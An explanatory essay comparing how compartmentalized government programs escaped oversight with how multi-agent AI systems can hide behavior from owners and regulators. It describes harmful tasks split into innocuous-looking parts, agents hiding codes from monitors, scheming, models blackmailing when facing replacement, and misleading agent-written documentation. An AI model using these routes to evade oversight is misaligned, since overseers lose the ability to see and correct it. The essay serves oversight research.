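1. Overseers did not know what to ask about. Nobody on the intelligence committees could ask about the CIA program that Leon Panetta canceled in 2009, because none of them had heard of it.
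2. The people under review controlled the access list. Oliver North decided that a lawyer sent to check the legality of his work had no need to know the details.
3. Each office saw a part that looked lawful. North's courier reported on weapons to North and on humanitarian aid to the State Department.
4. Money and records ran outside the normal channels, as with the Enterprise's Swiss accounts.
5. Subordinates spared their superiors knowledge. John Poindexter testified that he deliberately kept the diversion from President Reagan.

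One or two of these features can be enough to defeat an overseer. The A-12 had an ordinary contract and regular cost reports, but the office that would normally have checked them was kept off the access list. Some of the features can also arise without any intent to deceive. Somebody has to decide to open a Swiss account, but an office may see only its own part of a program even when nobody is trying to hide the rest.

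### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

Some overseers know that officials are withholding something from them, and others have no idea. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced this distinction in 1988, mainly for disputes between private parties, and *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applied it to government. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said there, the discussion is a shallow secret. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, it is a deep one. She can decide whether a shallow secret is worth investigating, but however vigilant she is, nothing would prompt her to investigate a deep one. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) pointed out that people who request records under the Freedom of Information Act have the same difficulty, because they can hardly ask for information they don't know exists.

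State secrets are seldom completely deep or shallow, since some officials know them, others suspect something and most people know nothing. Pozen therefore proposed measuring depth by how many people know a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. The number alone can mislead. Pozen imagines the CIA secretly planning to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers would barely raise the number, but they may well get the plan called off because their main duty is to enforce the law. Two lawyers who were newly told about the surveillance program had a similar effect, although dozens of people already knew about it.

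How deep a secret is also depends on how broadly one describes it, and Pozen admitted he had no general solution. Everyone knew after September 11 that the president was trying to defeat terrorists, so in that very broad sense no counterterrorism program could come as a complete surprise. Officials can exploit this by describing a program to Congress in general terms and later saying they informed Congress. The dispute over the spy satellite agency's headquarters was largely of this kind.

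Making a secret shallower does not always solve the problem. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, pointed to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal conduct. Senator Jay Rockefeller, for example, knew about the surveillance program but could do little about it.

### Why insiders keep control of what overseers learn

An overseer who has heard of a program still needs access to it, and insiders usually control that access. The German sociologist Max Weber gave a reason to expect this in *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968). He thought that anyone who relies on trained officials, whether a monarch, an elected president or a member of parliament, is an amateur facing experts, and that the officials increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret.

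Weber accepted that diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but he argued that officials extend it much further because it gives them power. He said they resist a parliament's attempts to gather information itself, for example through investigations. They prefer a parliament that is "poorly informed, and hence powerless", but only as far as its ignorance suits their interests. The War Department behaved much like this when it told a House subcommittee just enough about the Manhattan Project to get funding.

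Weber also thought that secrecy could weaken the ruler it was supposed to serve. A constitutional king can check what his officials tell him against public criticism, but an absolute monarch must rely on the officials alone. When Frederick the Great of Prussia ordered an end to serfdom, his officials ignored the orders, which they saw as an amateur's passing ideas. Reagan had a similar problem with the Iran initiative, because few people outside the operation knew enough to correct what its managers told him.

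Weber attributed official secrecy to a "sure power instinct", a claim that is difficult to test. The Pentagon's access rules would keep out most legislators even if officials cared only about preventing leaks.

Weber's theory fits ordinary officials better than it fits North. In Weber's model, a modern office keeps written files and separates public money from private property, and both practices help auditors. North hid his work partly by departing from these practices. He left some memos out of the filing system and put profits from selling government missiles into private accounts.

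### Inspections and alarms

Legislatures have two main ways to discover what officials do not volunteer. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls them police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) explain that this is direct but takes a lot of resources. With a fire alarm, Congress creates a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies for it. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are more efficient, so a Congress that rarely patrols isn't necessarily neglecting its job. The prospect of an alarm may also deter officials from misbehaving.

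*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) contrasted scholars who assumed that officials would use their expertise to mislead legislators with others who assumed that oversight could limit this. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Legislators' laziness is therefore unlikely to be the main reason secret programs escape oversight.

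A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to raise the alarm. Under the theory, as Hall and Miler (2008) described it, disaffected interests will always do this. But people with a grievance against a secret program often don't know they have one. Defendants in terrorism trials could not complain about missing evidence from a surveillance program they had never heard of. Contractors' employees may know about a problem, but the access rules limit what they can show a legislator. Foreign governments sometimes know a good deal, but they have no congressional committee to complain to.

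Even so, outsiders and insiders raised the alarm in several of the best-known cases.

| What came to light | How it first came to light |
|---|---|
| The Army's Intelligence Support Activity, early 1980s | Partly by accident, while congressional investigators looked into a private raid |
| Missing money in Yellow Fruit, 1983 | Insiders: two members accused their commander |
| The contra supply network, 1986 | Outsiders: Costa Rica revealed the airstrip, and the Sandinistas shot down a plane |
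| Arms sales to Iran, 1986 | Outsiders: a Lebanese magazine |
| The diversion of profits to the contras, 1986 | Inspection, but only after the arms sales had become public |
| The A-12's overrun, 1989 and 1990 | Inspection by Pentagon cost analysts |
| The spy satellite agency's building and reserve, 1994 and 1995 | Mostly inspection of its finances |
| Warrantless surveillance, 2005 | Insiders who talked to a newspaper |
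| The CIA's unreported counterterrorism program, 2009 | An insider: the agency's new director |

Inspectors did best with programs that overseers already knew about, where they found high costs and unspent money. When most overseers had never heard of an operation, its exposure usually began with someone other than an inspector. All nine cases became public, so they can't show how often inspectors miss a hidden program. But the pattern makes sense, because inspectors work from a list of programs and cannot easily inspect one that is not on it.

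Inspection also matters after an alarm. Congress established most of the details of Iran-Contra with subpoenas it issued after the main operations were public, although the University of Groningen's *Oversight Powers of Congress*, an outline of American government, credits congressional oversight with disclosing violations of law in 1987.

### A scheme split over five compartments

Suppose that an agency has 50 compartments and an inspector reads 10 of them, chosen at random. If officials keep an improper scheme in one compartment, the inspector has a 20 percent chance of seeing all of it. Now suppose they divide the scheme into five parts and put each part in a different compartment. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five compartments out of 50. In 252 of them, all five are among the inspector's ten, so the chance of seeing the whole scheme is

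252 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.00012, or 0.012 percent.

That is about 1 in 8,400. But the inspector is now much more likely to see at least one part. In 658,008 of the 2,118,760 possible arrangements, none of the five parts is among the ten compartments, so the chance of seeing one or more is 1 − 658,008 / 2,118,760, or about 69 percent.

Splitting the scheme therefore helps the officials only if each part looks harmless on its own. If any one part would give them away, they are safer keeping everything in one compartment. If the inspector needs any two parts to recognize the scheme, the chance of catching it is about 26 percent, still higher than the original 20 percent. If the inspector needs any three, the chance falls to 4.8 percent.

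These figures assume that nobody knows in advance which compartments the inspector will choose, that the inspector understands everything in them, and that the inspector doesn't use notes from earlier visits. They also assume that the whole scheme is inside the 50 compartments. The Enterprise's bank accounts were not in any official compartment, so an inspector could have read every compartment without finding them.

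A spy who steals ten of the compartments at random has the same odds, and so would a reviewer who samples the logs of ten out of 50 AI agents. Agencies divide their secrets because the parts are worth less than the whole, but the division also hides the scheme from the inspector unless they give the inspector some way to connect the parts.

Hiring more inspectors does little if they can't compare notes. Suppose five inspectors split the 50 compartments and read ten each. Together they read every part of the scheme, but the chance that at least one of them sees all five parts is only about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700. Congress comes close to this arrangement when it divides secret programs among committees by jurisdiction and members may not discuss a restricted briefing with colleagues.

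An index of the contractors, bank accounts and aircraft that each compartment uses would improve the odds much more, and it wouldn't have to describe the work. An inspector who found one part of the scheme could look up which other compartments used the same account and read those too. If a shared detail links all five parts, and any one of them makes the inspector suspicious enough to search, the chance of seeing the whole scheme rises from 0.012 percent to 69 percent.

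That is probably too optimistic, since the officials designed each part to look lawful. Suppose each part the inspector reads has an independent one-in-ten chance of prompting a search. The chance of seeing the whole scheme is then about 9.6 percent, roughly 800 times as high as without the index. The index must also be complete and accurate, and the inspector must be able to open the compartments it points to. An index could have exposed the wire transfer that linked the Iran and contra operations only if it had covered the Enterprise's payments.

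A spy could use the index too. The agency can limit the danger by letting very few people search it, but if all of them work for the programs under review, insiders again decide what the overseer can find.

### Concealment that nobody planned

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the temperature at liftoff was 36 degrees.

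Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's engineers knew that hot gas had been eroding the seals on shuttle flights, yet nobody responsible for safety stopped the flights. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the way NASA divided its work, and its overseers' dependence on others for information, had obscured how serious the problem was. She called this structural secrecy, and rejected the usual explanation that individuals had kept bad news from their superiors.

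Before each launch, NASA held a four-level review that began with the contractors and ended with senior administrators. The review was open and adversarial, but those administrators relied on the project groups for engineering analysis. When a group judged the erosion acceptable, it passed that judgment up with its evidence, and each later assessment built on it. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, lost people to budget cuts, and could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. Safety staff generally heard about a problem only if engineers had already classified it as serious.

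NASA's overseers could therefore attend the reviews and see the documents, but know only what the people they were checking thought important. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, listed other obstacles from Vaughan's book on the accident, including technical jargon and too much information, so giving overseers more documents can make this kind of secrecy worse.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found some evidence that supports this explanation. In 1985 NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of O-ring damage, and the booster's project manager then waived the restriction six times in a row. The senior managers who approved *Challenger*'s launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers. Several inches of paperwork from the readiness reviews for that flight did not mention the O-ring problems. The commission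 also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the day before the launch.

But its inquiry also found choices that look less innocent. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall center, confirmed that he had decided not to pass Thiokol's concerns to the next level. As the joint problems became worse, NASA minimized them in management briefings and reports, according to the Presidential Commission.

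Vaughan herself had expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she changed her mind at the National Archives, where she concluded that investigators had misunderstood the managers' technical language. The managers had followed NASA's procedures, and they believed they understood the risk because shuttles kept returning safely.

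Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, thought that Vaughan's own evidence contradicted her. She had written that senior officials "purposefully weakened" the internal safety system, and Allinson objected to calling the result a mistake. He argued that following the reporting rules did not excuse managers who failed to pass on an urgent warning. He also cited the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, who used past performance to estimate the risk of a crash at about 1 in 100 per launch, whereas NASA's management had put it at 1 in 100,000.

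Meiksins was mostly persuaded by Vaughan but saw a gap in her reasoning. Managers who followed the rules did not necessarily act in good faith, because people can use rules as cover. Vaughan also had limited access to events at Thiokol, where the engineers may have been more worried before the launch than the surviving record suggests.

Allinson is right that officials who cut safety staff to save money made a choice and can be blamed for its consequences. But wanting to save money is different from wanting to hide the O-ring damage. The Presidential Commission concluded that neither Thiokol's management nor NASA's project managers appeared to believe the erosion risk was critical. If so, they could have played the risk down in briefings without meaning to deceive anyone. Vaughan's account of how senior managers lost sight of the danger therefore holds up reasonably well, although it does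 not clear everyone involved.

In February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. Foam had been coming loose for years, and engineers had again come to accept it. The accident board's report drew close parallels with *Challenger*, but it does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote the relevant chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

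### Telling the cases apart

Concealment is deliberate when someone withholds a fact they know an overseer would want. In chosen ignorance, someone suspects the fact but avoids learning it, or arranges for others not to mention it. In unplanned concealment, nobody tries to hide or avoid the fact, but it does not reach the overseer in a form that makes its importance clear.

One way to distinguish deliberate concealment, chosen ignorance and unplanned concealment is to ask insiders a direct question. People who are hiding something will refuse, evade or lie. Someone who chose ignorance can truthfully say he doesn't know, as Elliott Abrams could on some details after being careful not to ask North many questions. Where nobody planned the concealment, people will usually explain what they know, although they may not know enough between them to answer fully.

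The overseer should ask more than one person. On its own, Langhorne Motley's honest but false answer to senators in 1985 would have suggested an innocent gap in communication.

Real cases often combine unintended and deliberate concealment. The access rules on the A-12 may not have been meant to hide anything from overseers, but a former Pentagon analyst said that an admiral also suppressed bad figures. The people who design a compartment may intend only to stop spies, and someone else can later use it to hide from Congress.

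Each cause needs a different remedy. Punishment and independent investigators can deter deliberate concealment. Chosen ignorance becomes harder when a superior has to sign for a decision, which is the purpose of a presidential finding. Neither remedy does much to prevent unplanned concealment. After *Challenger*, managers responsible for the flawed decisions transferred or retired early, and NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters. But the safety offices at its centers still got their money from the programs they checked, Vaughan wrote, and this had not changed when *Columbia* was lost.

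## Would dividing an organization of AI agents hide its behavior from the people in charge?

Developers divide work among AI agents much as NASA divided it among offices, usually without meaning to hide anything. The owner of such a system has powers that no congressional committee had, such as recording every step the agents take. Dividing the work can still hide the system's behavior from an owner who relies on summaries. It could hide much more from a regulator or a legislature if the owner has something to conceal.

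### How developers divide the work

An agent organization consists of many AI agents with separate roles in a common task. Typically a coordinating agent splits up the task and gives the parts to other agents, often called subagents. In Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI developer Anthropic, a programmer gives instructions to a main agent, which can start a subagent to search the code or run tests. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). Most subagents don't see the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has read. They start from a message summarizing the task and return only a summary of their results. A message that passes a task or a result between agents is called a handoff.

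Subagents can start their own subagents, down to five levels below the main conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that each summary independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping a troubling detail. A detail found at the fifth level has to pass through five summaries to reach the main agent and a sixth to reach the programmer. The chance that it reaches the programmer is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 percent, so a warning can get lost without any agent concealing it.

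Most of the reasons for dividing work this way are practical. Search results and test logs would otherwise build up in the main agent's context, which slows its responses and raises costs, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains. Subagents can also work in parallel, and some can run on cheaper models. Limiting their tools improves security, because an agent that can only read files can't delete them by mistake or by following instructions on a malicious web page.

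Privacy is another reason, because an agent that handles two customers' requests in the same context may reveal one customer's data to the other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, suggest giving agents a separate context for each task and each principal, and only the data they are authorized to pass on. Context isolation, which means giving each agent only the information its task needs, closely resembles the need-to-know rule. The same report, which the Australian research organization Gradient Institute prepared for its government, lists information scattered across agents as a cause of failed oversight.

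Sometimes the divisions follow a company's departments. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes a new employee. It has to coordinate with one agent that sets up computer access and another that handles payroll.

Few companies had gone that far by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and had yet to see one deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Agents generally did not coordinate, with coding tools the main exception. Customer-service systems sometimes routed a query from one agent to another, but they usually passed on the full context, and often only one agent was active at a time. A reviewer can read such an exchange from start to finish. Concerns about division therefore apply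 mostly to coding tools and to the larger systems that companies may build next.

### The principal-agent argument

Economists have long studied what happens when someone delegates work to a person who knows more about it than they do. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply this theory to AI. The principal in their argument can be a human or a coordinating agent. It has two premises and a conclusion:

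1. Agents receive information for their own tasks that does not automatically reach the principal.
2. A fully informed principal would have to see every intermediate step of every agent and process all of it, which is costly.
3. Therefore some relevant facts, about what an agent knew and what it did with that knowledge, escape the principal at the time.

The premise that agents receive only task-specific information is true of Claude Code almost by definition. It holds less well for customer-service systems that pass on the full context. Information that isn't shared automatically may still be available. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file that the programmer can open, though by default it deletes these transcripts after 30 days. The House Intelligence Committee had no such access to Oliver North's files.

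Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why a human principal can't observe everything. Models do much of their work in internal calculations that people cannot interpret, and the reasoning they write down may not be what led to their answer. Checking the work can also take longer than doing it. When the paper appeared in January 2026, models could complete tasks that take a person about five hours, up from about 30 minutes a year earlier. If the principal is an AI agent, the main limit is its context window, which can't hold everything the subagents have read. Models also tend to lose information in very long texts.

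All this makes full observation difficult, but an overseer rarely needs it. Automated tests can check a program without anyone reading how an agent wrote it, although they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. A second model could also read a long log piece by piece afterward. Rauba and colleagues reply that no principal can observe everything at once. That makes it hard to stop a harmful action in progress, but it matters less for a later investigation. Their conclusion covers only what the principal fails to see "at the time", and someone can still read the log afterward if it survives.

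Missing information does not by itself make an agent work against its principal, so the paper adds a claim about scheming. It defines scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance a goal that conflicts with the principal's. The paper argues that this is rational for an agent that has such a goal, private information and some awareness of how closely it is watched. Scheming can take two forms familiar to economists. In moral hazard, after getting the job, the agent does something the principal can't see. In adverse selection, the agent hides what kind of agent it is to get the job, for example by behaving well until people trust it with more power.

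The paper illustrates moral hazard with a gold mine. A good find is worth $2,000 to the employer and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. The employer can't see how hard the miner works. With a fixed wage the miner has no reason to make an effort, so the employer can expect only $1,000 before wages. A $100 bonus for a good find changes this. If the miner now works hard, the employer's expected profit is

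(2/3 × $1,900) + (1/3 × $500) ≈ $1,433.

Hard work adds one third to the miner's chance of earning the bonus, so it is worthwhile if the effort costs the miner less than about $33.

The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because the employer knows that the miner wants money, but it is much less clear what reward would get a language model to disclose something it would otherwise withhold. Rauba and colleagues leave the design of such incentives to future research. Unlike the mine's employer, however, an owner of AI agents has the simpler option of reading a record of the work.

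The evidence that agents have conflicting goals is also limited. The paper relies largely on simulations, such as tests in which models faced replacement and some resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. These tests show that models can act against their principals under pressure, but not how often subagents do so during ordinary work. The paper justifies treating agents as rational by arguing that developers train them to optimize an objective. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, which depends on agents pursuing goals that nobody trained them to have.

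The conclusion about unobserved facts doesn't depend on scheming, because honest mistakes can also go unnoticed if nobody sees enough of the work. In 2025, Reid and colleagues judged that most of the risk to organizations came from unreliable agents rather than from agents capable of strategic deception.

### When the records are complete but nobody understands them

Reid and colleagues describe two ways oversight can fail even when one organization controls every agent. In oversight saturation, the agents do more than human reviewers can properly check. In oversight illegibility, each step is logged and readable, but a reviewer can't reconstruct what the whole system did.

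Agents can easily produce more steps than a reviewer can check. Suppose 50 agents each take one step a minute, and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to check a step. The agents would take 3,000 steps an hour, and the reviewer could check 180 of them, or 6 percent. Checking every step would take 17 reviewers, and none of them would see the whole task.

Reviewers also become less careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. The paper draws on Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more work is automated, the less practice operators get, so they may be least prepared to take over when they are most needed. Much of the paper's evidence comes from chatbots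 and older kinds of automation, and studies of people supervising agents are only starting to appear. But these pressures should be stronger with agents, which produce more material and work faster.

Illegibility is a different problem, and more time to read doesn't necessarily solve it. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's assistant to book a trip to Sydney for a conference. The assistant passes an accurate request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from the head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Nothing in the assistant's log is false, and the booking agent's assumption is usually correct. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to compare what the assistant left out with what the booking agent assumed.

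Finding which agents misunderstood each other is easy when there are only two. With *n* agents, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might have misunderstood each other, or 1,225 for 50 agents. Most systems have fewer pairs to check because they don't let every agent communicate with every other, but a misunderstanding can pass through several agents before it causes any harm.

Tracing the cause of a failure may therefore be difficult even with good records. Sometimes the record is incomplete, and sometimes the decisive step is hard to identify even in a complete record. There may also be no decisive step, if the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. *POIROT* (2026), a paper on finding which agent caused a failure, describes human evaluation as the best available standard for debugging these systems, but it is expensive and reviewers often disagree.

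An overseer can treat the reasoning that a model writes while it works as evidence about what the agent did, as long as it isn't the only evidence. This reasoning is usually too long for people to review, and it can leave out biases that influenced the answer, according to *Research with AI Agents* (2026). But Reid and colleagues point out that the model uses the written reasoning to work out its response, and that it can't solve some tasks without writing certain things down.

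The Gradient Institute's account, which draws on research findings and industry consultations, makes a good case that both failures are likely in large agent organizations, but it doesn't estimate how often they happen. How much they matter also depends on what the owner does with the records.

### What an owner can do that Congress could not

Congress spent months reconstructing Iran-Contra from shredded files, recovered messages and testimony that often conflicted. The owner of an agent organization can log every message and tool call from the start, and can read the log without the agents' permission. The owner can also stop an agent mid-task or change what it is allowed to do.

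The owner can even run the whole task again, but a model's output varies by chance, so a second run from the same starting point may turn out differently. If a system misbehaves in one run out of 100, there is about an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) that 20 repeat runs will show nothing wrong. A complete log of the original run is therefore better evidence of what happened.

Overseers can also question an agent afterward. Claude Code can resume most finished subagents with their full history of tool calls, results and reasoning, which is more exact than any human witness's memory. But the agent's explanation may still be wrong. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied agents that made decisions in pairs and found that how they assigned responsibility had little to do with how much they had compromised. It warns against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

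The five features that hid American programs from their overseers apply to AI agents to different degrees.

**Not knowing what to ask about** is less of a problem for an owner of AI agents than it was for Congress, because the owner's software can list the agents it has started. Claude Code shows running subagents as a tree and counts how many others each has started. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another. A tool can now do this for the agents it launches, but it may miss one that an agent started through an outside service. A subagent may also keep running unnoticed after the agent that launched it has been shut down. Even a complete list of agents doesn't necessarily show the owner what their combined work will accomplish.

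**Control of the access list** carries over least. North could decide that a government lawyer had no need to know about his operation, but a subagent has no such authority over its owner. In Claude Code, a message from one agent never counts as the user's approval, and it can't change another agent's permissions. Agents can sometimes get around limits on their own access by asking an agent with more access to act for them, since models tend to trust such requests. That could do harm, but it wouldn't take away the owner's access. The coordinating agent has some influence over what the owner learns, because it writes the summary that the owner reads first.

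**Parts that look harmless.** This feature of compartments carries over almost completely to AI agents. Suppose one agent compiles a list of a company's employees, another writes a reminder about expiring passwords, and a third builds a login page. Each task is ordinary office work, but together they could be an attempt to steal passwords. No agent has an obvious reason to refuse its part, and a reviewer who reads only one agent's log has little reason to object. A reviewer who samples the logs faces the same odds as the inspector of 50 compartments. The owner can improve those odds by searching all the logs together, but has to know what to look for.

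**Money and records outside the normal channels.** Agents can influence one another through shared files without exchanging messages, so a log of messages alone may miss the connection. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents might learn to communicate in hidden codes if monitoring conflicts with their objectives. A more immediate problem arises when one company's agents deal with another's. Each company keeps its own logs and can't normally see inside the other's system, so work that crosses this boundary is hidden from the owner, much as the Enterprise's bank accounts were hidden from Congress, even if nobody intended to hide it.

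**Sparing superiors knowledge.** Poindexter had to decide to keep the diversion from Reagan, but a subagent can leave its owner just as uninformed without anyone deciding to, because it is designed to return a short summary. This may suit people who want to be able to deny knowledge. A company can also choose not to store what users send to its agents. Chan and colleagues note that it may do so to respect users' privacy, but investigators then have less to find. Complete logs make deniability harder because they show what a manager could have read and which actions he approved. They don't show whether he understood each request, which is harder to do when he approves two hundred in a day.

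Dividing the work therefore gives an owner many ways to remain ignorant, but the owner can change most of them. Overseers outside the company are in a much weaker position. A regulator or a customer may not know which agents exist, cannot access the system, and sees only the records the owner hands over.

### Drift, concealment and misuse

An agent organization can go wrong without any plan to deceive. In 2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Another agent, unable to find the list, created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real and spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues call this shared-understanding drift. People were watching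 closely enough to notice the mistake, but an owner who read only the agents' summaries might have believed in the list too.

Deliberate concealment would be more dangerous than unintentional concealment, because an agent that hides its conduct could adjust its reports to what its overseer is likely to check. Dividing the work might make concealment harder. A subagent that sees only a small part of a task has less opportunity to pursue a large plan, and agents that coordinate through handoffs leave a record. But agents built on the same model may behave alike without communicating. If the model tends not to report a certain kind of problem, a subagent may omit it and the coordinating agent may fail to ask about it.

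In the third case, the agents follow instructions, and a human uses them to hide something from other people. An executive might hide a project from the company's board, or an official might hide one from a legislature. The owner's powers no longer protect anyone, because the person hiding the project decides what to log and when to delete the logs.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines an extreme version of this. It argues that people who seize power have traditionally needed many others to cooperate, and that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Dividing the work could add another route, because a leader might not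 need disloyal AI systems if each agent received only a part of the plan that looked lawful.

Far less dramatic abuses also become easier when fewer people know about them. Insiders, such as the accusers in Yellow Fruit and the Justice Department's lawyers, exposed several of the American programs or forced changes to them. If AI agents had done the work, some of these people would not have held the jobs that let them see the problems.

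The number of people who know about a program also affects whether anyone reports it. At least 80 people attended the meeting at which the NSA's director explained the surveillance program. If each person who knows about an improper program has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 80 people reports it is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80 percent. If three people run the program with the help of AI agents, the chance is about 6 percent. The 2 percent is invented, but shortening an access list to reduce the number of possible spies also reduces the number of possible whistleblowers.

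An AI agent could refuse an improper order too, and developers can train models to do so. But copies of one model tend to make the same judgments, so if one sees nothing wrong with an instruction, the others will probably accept it as well. For the same reason, a model that reliably refused would be harder to get around than a group of employees, some of whom might go along. Dividing the task weakens this protection, because an agent that sees only its own part may not recognize that the whole is improper.

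A company that uses a model through an outside provider may leave some evidence with that provider, which can in principle see the model's inputs and outputs. The company can avoid leaving this evidence by running the model on its own computers.

Human staff don't always refuse or report orders like these either. Robert Earl helped North shred documents, but he could still describe the shredding afterward. An AI agent that deletes files on its owner's orders can provide evidence of the deletion only if someone keeps the agent's log where the owner can't delete it.

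## What have experiments with divided AI agent organizations found?

Most experiments on agent organizations measure how the agents behave, and very few measure what a person supervising them could find out. The agents' behavior still matters to an overseer, because if agents act differently in a group, an owner who has tested only a single agent may trust the group too much.

### The same model, alone and in an organization

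In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organizations of agents running on the same model. Each task set a business goal against an ethical concern.

Ten of the tasks were consulting projects inspired by real enforcement cases, such as a lender's settlement over discrimination. In the organizations, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent got a list of the roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing. Seven language models graded each proposal for business value and ethics. The ethics rubric came from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Most of the authors work at Anthropic.

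The other two tasks were programming projects, which a manager agent divided among coding agents. One program recommended news articles and could attract more views by promoting fake ones. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran the finished programs and counted the fake articles and the missed cases of sepsis, so they needed no graders.

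With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics in all three settings. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows the organizations' average minus the single agents' average.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
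| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused the consulting work more often, and refusals earned very high ethics scores, but this explains only part of the gap. On the graders' original seven-point scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organizations with refusals included and 2.27 points higher without them. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also gave the organizations lower marks, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. They rated only 74 proposals, with one rater per proposal, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

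The gap varied by model, so it is hard to treat as a general property of organizations. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in two settings but was unchanged in the third. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format.

### Did dividing the work cause the gap?

The transcripts suggest that it did. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part of the work. Some of these narrow agents ignored emails from worried colleagues and then stopped writing to those colleagues.

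One client, a bank that wanted to earn more from lending, mentioned that its most profitable customers often included lower-income households and certain minority communities. A single agent refused to help target them and proposed fairer loans. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organization of agents recommended looking for customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

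An overseer who read that proposal could have seen the targeting but would not have known that some of the agents had objected, because all that remained of their concerns was the advice on documentation.

In one run of the news task, the written record was more misleading. The organization's documentation described a system that would minimize misinformation, but the code ranked articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. Different agents had written the documentation and the code, and neither had seen the other's work. Fake articles made up 88 percent of the recommendations, compared with 20 percent for a single agent's program. The documentation would have misled an owner who read only that, but running the program was enough to expose the problem.

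The researchers picked these examples, and their statistical evidence on information barriers is weaker. They tested 90 consulting organizations that differed in size, roles, structure and who could email whom. Structure and connections made little difference to the scores. If agents behaved badly because they lacked information, the better-connected organizations should have done noticeably better. Perhaps an agent with a narrow job disregards ethical concerns even when it hears about them. Dividing responsibility would then be a bigger problem than dividing information, but the study did not separate the two. The paper's introduction also mentions experiments in which adding reviewers failed to close the gap, but the paper gives no results for them.

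Shen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people got models to help with a harmful task by splitting it into parts that each looked harmless.

### A checker that cannot see the sources

Compartments can also serve as a safeguard. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, points out that human institutions separate duties and have people check one another instead of relying on everyone to be trustworthy. Waites built a writing system that works similarly. An agent called the Composer drafts a text from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources, and the Critic judges the draft without seeing the sources.

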